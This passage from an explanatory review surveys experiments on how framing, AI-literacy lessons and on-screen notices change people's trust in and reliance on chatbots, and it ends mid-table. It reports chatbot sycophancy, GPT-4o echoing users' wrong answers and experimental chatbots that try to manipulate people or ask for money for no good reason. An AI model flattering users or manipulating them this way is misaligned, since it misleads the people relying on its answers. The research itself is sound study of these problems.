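Describing a system as a machine can raise people's opinion of it. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched another person and an artificial agent make the same kind of decision, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of decisions in the same way, so the two performed equally well. After each decision, participants rated how confident the decision-maker seemed, from 0 to 100.

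In the third of seven experiments, the "computer algorithm" and the other person differed only in their label. Participants gave the algorithm an average confidence of 57 and the person 48, and they also rated the algorithm as more competent and trustworthy. The confidence gap was smaller, at 63 against 59, when the task was to decide which of two countries had more people. There was no overall gap when the task was to recognize the emotion on a face.

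In another experiment, the label also affected behaviour. Participants looked for the striped pattern themselves, then saw advice and could change their answer. They switched in about 30% of cases where the advice conflicted with their answer, and they switched more often when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm than from another participant, although the advice was equally accurate.

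The last experiment helps explain why. Participants first watched two algorithms, one of which was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time. People still saw the algorithm that had started out better as more confident (59 against 55), and trusted it more. Their beliefs about an algorithm's accuracy affected how they saw its later decisions.

This suggests why "it's only a computer program" may not make anyone more careful. Many people expect a computer to answer factual questions better than a person would. The experiments are an inexact guide, because Colombatto and Fleming compared an algorithm with a human stranger, whereas testing a deflationary message means comparing two ways of seeing the same chatbot. In the knowledge and advice tasks, they also told participants that the algorithm was "built and trained to complete this task", which is itself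 a recommendation. The experiments were small, with 52 to 113 participants each, and the researchers registered five of the seven before May 2023, when chatbots were new to most people.

### A warning that people ignored

If neutral descriptions have little effect, a negative one might have more. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested a description far harsher than "it just predicts words". They told 33 people in a laboratory that an AI system had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky". They told another 31 that it had improved performance and was "reliable" and "safe". Neither group actually had an AI system, but the researchers told everyone that it was switched on for half of the task and off for the other half.

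Participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Both groups expected to do better with the AI on, and the negative description made no clear difference to this. Both also did somewhat better when they thought the AI was on, as in a placebo effect, and a statistical model of their reaction times suggested that they were taking in information faster. In an online repeat with 95 people, the negative description again did not lower expectations.

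Kloft and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards expecting AI to help, but the set-up may have encouraged this. The researchers attached electrodes to participants' fingers and told them that the AI would adjust the task's difficulty to their stress and performance, which sounds helpful however the AI had been introduced. Participants may also have doubted that anyone would build a system to make them perform worse. The study measured what people expected of themselves, not whether they would believe a chatbot's answer. Still, it suggests that a few discouraging sentences may not outweigh what people already think about AI.

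### Telling people what an AI wants

People seem more willing to accept a description of a chatbot's motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told people before a conversation that a chatbot had no motives, that it cared about them, or that it would try to manipulate them. According to MIT News, half of each group then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early LLM, and the other half talked to a version of ELIZA.

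Telling people that a chatbot "has no motives" is a kind of deflationary message, and it changed their beliefs. Pataranutaporn told ASU News in *Friend or foe?* that both the neutral and the positive statements strongly influenced users' beliefs about the chatbot's motives. People who thought the chatbot cared also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

That last result compares people by what they came to believe, not by which statement they heard. A pleasant conversation might lead someone to conclude both that the chatbot cared and that it was trustworthy, whatever the researchers had said beforehand. Because the comparison group heard the neutral statement, "it has no motives," the experiment can't show whether that statement makes people trust a chatbot less than hearing nothing.

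Experiments with live conversations are harder to interpret because the description of a chatbot can change what the user types and therefore what the chatbot produces. Scientific American reported that people who believed the GPT-3 chatbot cared wrote more positively to it, and its replies became more positive, while people who thought it manipulative wrote more negatively and got more negative replies. This didn't happen with ELIZA. Someone who has just learned that a chatbot continues text might write longer and clearer requests, get better answers, and end up trusting it more for good reason. Researchers can hold the chatbot's behaviour constant by preparing its answers in advance, as Chen and colleagues did.

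### Telling people what an AI values

One description did appear to reduce how much people used an AI's output. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts on topics such as a favourite food or a holiday. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested the next few words, which they could accept by pressing a key. Before writing, some participants saw charts of the AI's "values", which were GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey, including how important family, work and religion were in its life.

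On average, the AI wrote 36% of the final text for people who saw no charts and 24% for people who saw the charts at the start. The second group's texts were also less alike and contained more personal detail, such as a cornbread recipe that the women of a small town had envied.

There are several reasons for caution. Gao and colleagues tested two other versions, in which participants answered the values questions before seeing the AI's answers, and neither reduced the AI's share by a statistically clear amount. The comparison group also answered the 15 survey questions before writing, but participants in the only version with a clear effect did not, so the two groups differed in more than whether they saw the charts. The statistical test also treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The proportion of suggestions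 that people accepted hardly changed (7.7% against 8.7%).

A text about a favourite food has no right answer, so using less of the AI's wording doesn't show that people got better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, though it may still be what the writer wants. The result is interesting mainly because the researchers presented the AI as having values of its own, which is close to the opposite of saying it just predicts words, and people seem to have relied on it less. Unlike the statement that an AI predicts words, the charts gave people a reason to hold back that fitted the task, since a writer describing a family holiday may not want the AI's outlook in the text.

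### How the experiments compare

The six studies varied different things and measured different outcomes, so their results don't add up to a single estimate.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Main result | When they measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Machine, tool or companion video, or none | Beliefs, stated trust, agreement with answers | Companion video raised attributed capacities; no clear change in overall agreement | Within a session of about 20 minutes |
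| Inie and colleagues | Human-like or plain wording | Which product people would trust | No overall difference | While people read the descriptions |
| Colombatto and Fleming | "Computer algorithm" or another person | Perceived confidence, stated trust, switching to advice | Higher for the algorithm, except in judging emotions | During and just after the task |
| Kloft and colleagues | AI that helps or harms performance | Expected and actual performance | No clear effect of the description | Before, during and after a 17-minute task |
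| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | No motives, caring or manipulative | Perceived motives, trust and empathy | Statements changed perceived motives | After one conversation |
| Gao and colleagues | Charts of the AI's values, or none | Share of the text that the AI wrote | Lower in one of three versions | While people wrote |

Only the machine video explains word prediction, and none of the studies tested the sentence "it does not understand" by itself. Lessons that add practice or examples of errors and changes to the chatbot's own wording are different treatments.

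All six studies also ended on the day they began, whereas people usually hear about chatbots many times, from speakers who disagree, and use them in between. Chen and colleagues' second experiment gives some evidence of how quickly using a chatbot can affect opinions as much as a description does. Half of the participants rated LLMs before answering the questions with Theta, and the rest rated them afterwards. The average cognitive rating was 5.83 before the questions and 5.41 after them among people who had watched the companion video, and 5.33 before and 4.79 after among those who had watched the tool video. Eight answers from an unreliable chatbot lowered people's opinion of LLMs by about as much as the companion video had raised it. Theta was wrong half the time, though, and a chatbot that was nearly always right might have raised their opinion.

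## Experiments that teach how chatbots work

A lesson can do more than a description because a teacher can add examples of mistakes, advice on avoiding them and time to practise. The machine video made viewers warier of self-contradictory answers without any of these.

In five recent studies, researchers taught people about chatbots, then recorded what those people did or asked what they would do. Only one study counted how many right and wrong answers people accepted. Its lesson seems to have made students reject more right answers, without clearly helping them reject wrong ones.

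### Eight puzzles with ChatGPT's advice

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT that described its strengths. For 17 students, chosen at random, the text ended there. The other 19 read on to a lesson about three things:

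- **How ChatGPT works.** It predicts the next word, as a person might complete "The dog is ___". It does not think or experience the world like humans do, and is "simply an extremely large statistical model".
- **Where it fails.** It makes mistakes in mathematics and logic, invents facts and references, and repeats social biases, all in the same confident tone. Screenshots showed real examples.
- **How to use it.** The students should write clear requests, ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere.

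The students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction alone. They then tried eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if they rejected it, chose from four other options.

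| | Lesson (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63.2% (48 of 76) | 80.9% (55 of 68) |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% (37 of 76) | 55.9% (38 of 68) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discrimination | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

Students who had read the lesson accepted 63.2% of right answers and 48.7% of wrong ones, compared with 80.9% and 55.9% for students who hadn't. Acceptance was therefore 17.7 percentage points lower for right answers but only 7.2 points lower for wrong ones. Discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, was 14.5 points with the lesson and 25.0 without it.

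The rise in under-reliance was statistically significant, while the fall in over-reliance could easily be due to chance. Puppart and Aru didn't test the difference in discrimination. If a student's two acceptance rates were unrelated, the margin of error on that 10.5-point difference would be about 25 points, so the lesson could have made discrimination much worse or somewhat better. The difference would have vanished if the lesson group had accepted eight more right answers, which is fewer than one for every two students.

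The result also depends heavily on two puzzles, which accounted for 31 of the 41 times students rejected a right answer. One was a riddle about a lion hidden in one of three rooms, and the other asked how many ways someone could choose two training days that weren't consecutive. With different puzzles, the lesson might have had a different effect.

The two groups weren't perfectly matched either. The researchers excluded five students for reading the lesson in under 30 seconds but nobody for rushing the introduction, so only the lesson group lost its most careless readers. The comparison group had also just read a text that praised ChatGPT and mentioned no faults. Students who had read nothing might have accepted fewer right answers than this group, and compared with them, the lesson would look less harmful.

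### Why students rejected right answers

The lesson warned students that ChatGPT makes mistakes in mathematics and logic, and the experiment then gave them eight problems in those subjects. Students who took the warning seriously had reason to doubt all eight answers but no way to tell which four were wrong. The lesson also described ChatGPT's mistakes as unpredictable, and students could not follow its advice to ask again because they had only a screenshot.

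A general aversion to ChatGPT remains a plausible explanation for the result. Puppart and Aru doubt it because aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and with so few students, the true fall could have been as large as the rise in under-reliance.

The working in some of the wrong answers contained clues that they were wrong. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its conclusion. In another, it gave someone's age as 6 when the puzzle allowed only 3, 8, 12 or 14, and 21 students accepted that. The lesson group took no longer over their decisions than the others (an average of 1.56 minutes, compared with 1.64), although knowing that ChatGPT predicts words might be a reason to read its working more closely.

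Students who took longer to decide seem to have been more sceptical in general, so the extra time might not have helped much. They accepted fewer wrong answers, which Puppart and Aru see as a sign that over-reliance comes from quick thinking, but they also rejected more right answers. The two correlations with time were of similar size (−0.41 for over-reliance and 0.35 for under-reliance).

Students who rejected a wrong answer also usually failed to find the right one. They picked it in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On the puzzle about two inaccurate clocks, 18 students rejected ChatGPT's answer and one of them found the right time. Over all eight puzzles, the average student got 43% right, while someone who accepted every ChatGPT answer would have got 50%. The design lowered scores further, because students who rejected a right answer could no longer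 choose it.

The lesson group's acceptance rates would do more harm with a better chatbot. In the earlier example, where the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the user alone is right 60% of the time, the user's final accuracy would be 85.8% with the comparison group's acceptance rates and 79.8% with the lesson group's. These figures assume that people would accept a better chatbot's answers at the same rates, which may not be true, since better answers might look more convincing.

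Students who read the lesson felt better informed than the comparison group about how ChatGPT works (3.37 against 2.77 out of 4) and how to use it wisely. They didn't feel clearly better informed about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew about them.

### Learning which questions to ask

An Australian trial had more encouraging results with a lesson that told people which questions to avoid. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) recruited adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education. They randomly assigned people to watch a 3-minute-40-second animation, look through seven images with the same content, or see an unrelated poster on healthy eating. The analysis covered 592 people.

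The lesson gave a reason for each piece of advice. The Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, which presents this material, advises people not to ask ChatGPT about their symptoms because it "might not have the full picture". It gives a similar reason for not asking ChatGPT to interpret a blood test, which doctors read alongside other information about the patient. It says people can ask ChatGPT to simplify information from a trusted source, though ChatGPT may miss some key points.

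Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT seven health questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). The four lower-risk questions were requests for general knowledge, such as "What is gout?" The three higher-risk ones, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for gout, needed clinical judgement.

| Average rating (1–5) | Animation | Images | Healthy-eating poster |
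|---|---|---|---|
| Would ask lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Would ask higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Gap between the two | 1.52 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| Trust in ChatGPT afterwards | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The animation almost doubled the gap between lower-risk and higher-risk questions, and the whole change came from the higher-risk ones. People who saw either version of the lesson also trusted ChatGPT less, but this didn't reduce their intention to ask it about gout or have it simplify a leaflet.

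The ratings measure people's intentions a few minutes after they were told what they should do. Ayre and colleagues point out that a change in intentions may not change behaviour. Someone who intends to avoid asking about symptoms may change their mind when their child has a fever at night. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since the lesson had just sorted similar questions into ones to try and ones to avoid.

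Participants in the trial sorted questions without seeing any of ChatGPT's answers, so the trial also doesn't show whether the lesson would help someone notice that a particular answer about gout was wrong. Avoiding a whole category of questions improves people's decisions only if the chatbot's advice in that category is worse than what they would otherwise rely on, which is a doctor for some people and a guess for others.

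The researchers wrote the lesson's main messages between November 2023 and May 2024, to fit what ChatGPT could do at the time. They note that ChatGPT has since gained the ability to draw on real sources, and that such lessons need updating as the technology changes. If chatbots get better at interpreting blood tests, advice not to ask about them could lead people to rely on chatbots too little. The reason for the advice will last longer, because even an excellent chatbot can't consider a medical history it hasn't been given.

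The trial also can't show which part of the lesson worked, as Ayre and colleagues acknowledge. The animation had a larger effect than the images, but participants had to stay on the page until the animation finished, whereas they could leave the images after a minute. They may have learned more from the animation simply because they spent longer on it.

### Two hours of practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* describes a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 practised with a chatbot, which neither the Estonian students nor the Australian adults did during their lessons. The French pupils learned how LLMs generate text, why their answers can be wrong and why fluent writing is no reason to accept them. The class then discussed common problems in chatbot answers. In small groups, the pupils predicted whether a request would get a good answer, tried it, judged the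 result and rewrote the request if necessary.

Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested request to the chatbot. Half the requests contained the details the chatbot needed, and half left some out, though nobody told the pupils this. The pupils had practised on different subjects, so they had to apply what they had learned to new material.

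| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested request when it was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Used it when it was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete request | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils were clearly less likely to use the incomplete requests, but they also used slightly fewer of the complete ones. The difference between the groups in how well they told the two kinds of request apart could have been due to chance.

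The evidence on judging answers is stronger. Workshop pupils' verdicts on whether a chatbot's answer was correct depended more on whether the request had been complete. The researchers had checked that complete requests usually produced good answers and incomplete ones poor answers, so this suggests that the pupils were better at telling good answers from poor ones. The measure is indirect, though. To protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers didn't collect the conversations, so they couldn't compare each verdict with the answer the pupil had seen.

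The workshop also seems to have taught pupils how to act on their doubts. Pupils who did not attend it scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a complete request with one of their own than when they kept it. Workshop pupils showed no such drop. They also scored about 5 points higher when they followed up an incomplete request with further questions, a gain not seen in the other group.

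The study's main weakness is that the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability or in how good their teachers were. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test two days later. Pupils in the other group had only one session, so none of them could be left out for missing a later test. If the missing pupils were weaker than average, leaving them out would make the workshop look more effective than it was. The workshop group's advantage was one point out of 20, which is small enough for such differences to explain.

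### Teaching people to ask for criticism

In the French workshop, pupils got better answers partly by changing what they asked. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether a more specialized lesson could help people counter sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The study randomly assigned 60 adults with little experience of chatbots to one of two lessons. Everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five general tips for writing requests. The other learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the request and asking for criticism and evidence.

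Participants completed two tasks before the lesson and two afterwards. In each, they ranked items by importance in an imagined survival situation, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. Their first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items the experts hadn't chosen. For every four more wrong items a participant started with, GPT-4o recommended about one more wrong item.

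The lesson made GPT-4o less likely to copy a participant's wrong item into the same position, reducing the odds by about three quarters relative to the change in the other group. But GPT-4o was just as likely as before to include the participant's wrong items somewhere in its advice, and the lesson made no clear difference to the accuracy of the final rankings.

Some of the improvement may not have come from the lesson. On a related measure, GPT-4o had agreed more closely with the sycophancy group's mistakes at the start, so that group had more room to improve. With only 60 participants, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement in final accuracy. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the comparison shows only what the extra training added.

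This lesson was meant to improve the chatbot's answers, whereas a deflationary message is meant to change how people treat the answers they get. In the formula for final accuracy, the lesson was meant to raise p, the share of answers that are right. A user who learned to ask for criticism could still accept whatever the chatbot said in reply.

### Playing the part of the model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough explanation of word prediction. It uses a 15-minute game in which the player takes the role of a language model in training. Players first predict the next token in a text, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers human raters would prefer. A wrong choice raises the player's error score, much as it would for a real model.

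The researchers randomly assigned American adults to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI, and analysed the results of 274 people. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no good reason, or recommended New York hotels with a bias towards certain ones. Players had about 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot than people who had watched the video. For example, 32% of the video group agreed to give money for no good reason, and a 42% cut in the odds would reduce this to about 22%. The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval running from a 66% cut to almost none.

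The game reduced the chatbot's success in all three situations, including the appeal for children. Fan and colleagues accept that it may have made players more resistant to persuasion in general, without helping them tell honest persuasion from manipulation. They see signs of discernment in the amounts people gave. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that had no good reason for asking ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the people who agreed after playing the game may have differed from those who agreed after watching the video, so the amounts are weak evidence. Participants also knew that they wouldn't lose real money.

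The players were harder to persuade than the people who watched the history video, but their stated trust in AI doesn't explain the difference. Stated trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, probably because the game and the video both covered AI's limitations. The players' higher ratings of their own AI literacy didn't explain the difference either. In the hotel task, players even rated the chatbot as more truthful than the comparison group did (6.2 against 5.3 out of 7).

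This may be partly because the game taught more than word prediction. It included examples of manipulative writing, had players write persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how a chatbot can use emotional appeals and personal details. Someone who has just written a manipulative message may recognize one a few minutes later, even if they remember nothing about tokens.

### Lessons about other AI systems

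Earlier lessons about AI systems other than chatbots sometimes did reduce over-reliance. In Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), participants read a short warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. According to Puppart and Aru, the warning significantly reduced over-reliance. They also describe an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In Estonia, by contrast, under-reliance increased.

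Chiang and Yin warned people about when to be careful. Someone who knows what kind of data a system learned from can notice when a new case looks different and trust the system less on it. The same warning is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its training text covers an enormous range of subjects and users can't see where the gaps are. Puppart and Aru also suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from how they trusted the simulated systems in earlier experiments.

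The effect of a lesson can also depend on how people judge their own ability. In a study of 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju compared those who took a tutorial on how AI advice can be wrong with those who did not. The tutorial helped people who had overestimated their ability, but may have harmed those who had underestimated it. People who doubt their own judgement may do better to take more advice from a good system, and a lesson on its mistakes could lead them to take less.

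Knowledge about AI can even make people rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (2026), a plan for a new experiment, cites a 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues in which people who had read about AI delegated a larger share of their decisions to it, by 14.1 percentage points. The AI improved the participants' performance on average, so doing this was often sensible. According to the plan, such a study reveals little about how informed people treat bad advice, because they received little of it.

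### Which part of a lesson helps

The five chatbot lessons combined different ingredients, and the researchers measured different outcomes.

| Lesson | How groups formed | Mechanism | Specific limits | Practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | At random | Word prediction | Several types of error, including mathematics and logic | None | More right answers rejected; no clear change for wrong ones |
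| Ayre and colleagues | At random | Basic facts about ChatGPT | Which health questions are risky | None | Lower intention to ask risky questions only |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Whole classes, by timetable | How LLMs generate text | Why answers can be incomplete or wrong | Judging answers and rewriting requests | Better judgements of answers; slightly higher scores |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | At random | General introduction to AI, for both groups | Sycophancy | None; five tips on requests | Less direct copying of users' errors; no clear gain in accuracy |
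| Fan and colleagues | At random | Word prediction and later training | Bias, invented facts and persuasion | Acting as the model | Less persuasion, for good causes and bad |

All five lessons included some explanation of the technology, so the explanation alone can't account for their different results. In the two lessons with the most selective effects, Australians learned to check whether a question depended on facts about the patient, and French pupils learned to check whether a request contained enough detail. The Estonian students learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes in logic, which was true but applied equally to every puzzle they were given. The comparison is only suggestive, since the lessons also differed in length, audience and measure of success.

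Research on false news supports this explanation more directly, because the researchers tested each piece of advice separately. *Unbundling Digital Media Literacy Tips* (2026) reports two experiments on advice for judging social media posts. Only advice to look at the source made people better at telling accurate posts from inaccurate ones, and the source was a very good guide to accuracy in these experiments. Advice to be generally sceptical did not help. Chatbot answers are harder to sort this way, because right and wrong ones come from the same source and in the same style.

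An explanation of word prediction could still help if it taught people to anticipate particular errors. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* gives the example of a programmer who asks an AI assistant for code to process a data file that the assistant can't see. The assistant doesn't know the names of the file's columns, so it fills in likely ones, such as "date" or "price", and the code fails if the real names are different. A programmer who understands why this happens can predict which lines will be wrong, and can prevent the error by pasting in the real names. The plan's hypothesis is that people with this understanding will take less bad advice, and will be more willing to take good advice afterwards because they blame the missing information rather than the assistant as a whole.

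Nobody has tested this on ordinary chatbot users by teaching the mechanism with and without such examples. An experiment could randomly give people an explanation of word prediction, a guide to where errors occur, both or neither, and then count how many right and wrong answers they accepted. It would need to be much larger than the Estonian study. If participants' answers varied as much as the students' did there, detecting a 10-point difference in how well people tell right answers from wrong ones would take about 200 people per group.

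## Notices and wording inside the chatbot

Someone who takes a lesson on chatbots in March may have forgotten it by November, when they ask one about a tax rule. A company can instead put the message on the screen at the moment of use, in at least four ways:

- a general notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which accompanies every answer
- impersonal wording, with "the system" in place of "I"
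- a display of several answers to the same question, which lets users see how much they vary
- a cue about one particular answer, such as a link to a source or a visible contradiction in the text

In experiments, general notices and impersonal wording have had small or inconsistent effects. Cues about a particular answer have done more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, though they can also mislead.

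### "I", "the system" and a voice

Critics of human-like language expect the word "I" to make people trust a chatbot too much. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90. The participants used an imitation chatbot whose answers contained either "I" or "the system", and appeared either as text alone or as text with speech.

Speech made the chatbot seem more human and raised people's ratings of the accuracy of its information. The chatbot's use of "I" had a much narrower effect, raising perceived accuracy and lowering perceived risk in only one of the contexts the researchers tested.

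Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, analysed the same changes among 1,530 adults from four generations. Speech again raised perceived human-likeness and accuracy, and the increase did not depend on generation. Using "I" had no general effect.

These results show the direction of the effects more clearly than their size. A study of 2,165 people split evenly between two versions would usually detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. Speech could therefore have a clear but small effect on perceived accuracy, and any general effect of "I" is probably slight.

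Gen Z, then aged 18 to 26, rated the chatbot as less human-like, less competent and less accurate than older people did. Baby Boomers were more likely to check what it said about medicines and health disorders, while Gen Z were more likely to check what it said about cooking.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured whether people accepted a chatbot's answers, which accuracy ratings don't show. Their experiment tested a related feature, friendliness. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same content with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!"

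The friendly style roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. It raised the odds by nearly as much when the answer was right, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The friendly style made no clear difference to overall accuracy. A plainer style might therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### One answer or ten

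A chatbot normally shows one answer, so users don't see that the same question could have produced a different one. Showing several answers comes closest to demonstrating word prediction rather than asserting it. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tried this with 19 people at their university, nearly all postgraduate students.

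Each participant considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb. They saw three formats in varying order: one answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. The researchers asked them to imagine having put the question to the model on ten separate occasions.

Seeing ten answers had no statistically significant effect on people's trust in the model or on how human it seemed. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a large effect. The participants also already had little tendency to see human qualities in machines, so the display had little to correct.

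The interviews are more informative, because people drew opposite conclusions from the display. One participant saw ten answers agree about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and thought the model "might be drawing from a reliable source or database". The display was meant to reveal word prediction, but here it encouraged the most common mistaken belief in Searchlight's poll.

Participants also interpreted disagreement between the answers in different ways. One took it to mean that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another thought the variety showed how knowledgeable the model was. Two found the variation human-like, one of them because a person asked the same thing ten times would also give different answers.

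Agreement between answers can also be misleading. In one puzzle, Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers. Clarissa must therefore have an elder brother, and Keira can't. Yet eight of the ten answers in the researchers' example began by naming Keira. Today's models should find this puzzle easy, but if a model usually gets a harder question wrong, showing more of its answers still makes the mistake look better supported.

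Still, variation can be useful evidence because some questions produce more of it than others. Someone who sees ten answers agree about Jupiter and contradict one another about Keira has a reason to check the answer about Keira first. The display therefore gives people evidence about a particular answer as well as showing them how the model works. Swoopes and colleagues measured people's opinions, so their study doesn't show whether either kind of information helps people reject wrong answers.

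### Reminders to verify

The best evidence on general notices comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), a study of 400 Americans. Participants answered two hard logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers selected the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

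One group saw the advice alone. A second saw each piece of advice followed by a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. A third saw the advice with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw advice that implied the answer without stating it.

| Form of advice | LSAT: right advice followed | LSAT: wrong advice followed | LSAT: discrimination | Jars: helpful advice followed | Jars: unhelpful advice followed | Jars: discrimination |
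|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

The table includes only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, people counted as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

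On the LSAT problems, the reminder seems to have reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Neither change was clearly significant by itself, although the fall in over-reliance was borderline. But the ratio of the acceptance rate for right advice to the rate for wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase.

That result needs replicating. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this ratio with the control group's, across three interventions and four measures of reliance, and only this one was significant. If the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result by luck. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but not negligible.

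With the jars, people who saw the reminder accepted both helpful and unhelpful advice less often, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. One possible explanation is that people can check an LSAT answer using only the problem itself, but they can't count the chickpeas hidden in the middle of a jar. However, people who saw the reminder spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, so there is little sign that they checked it more thoroughly. None of the three interventions clearly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

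Unlike the usual small print, this reminder was an instruction, formed part of each answer, and appeared only four times per participant. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice they see constantly. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) calls their experiment the most direct evidence so far that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

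A more specific notice can lower stated trust without clearly reducing a chatbot's influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner accurately warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI and not human made no detectable difference.

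The warning about agreement lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. It didn't reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship, but the experiment can't rule out a small effect on either.

People can't reliably report whether a notice affected them. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of the comparison group remembered seeing an AI label before their conversation, although they hadn't been shown one. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), Todkar asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was 3.12 for passages without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 for passages with one.

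### Cues about a particular answer

A notice shown with every answer gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike. A cue can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with one kind than the other.

Suppose again that a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and that 2% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones contain a contradiction. An answer with a contradiction has a 47% chance of being right, and an answer without one has a 92% chance. A notice shown with every answer leaves the chance at 90%.

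A constant notice could still help people tell right answers from wrong ones by prompting them to act on doubts they already have, as in the earlier example of the credulous user who becomes wary. That may be what happened with the LSAT problems. But the information they need to tell the difference has to come from the answer, their own knowledge or an outside check.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested cues of this kind with 308 Americans. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot that got half of them wrong. The researchers varied whether each chatbot answer came with links to sources, an explanation, both or neither.

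| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
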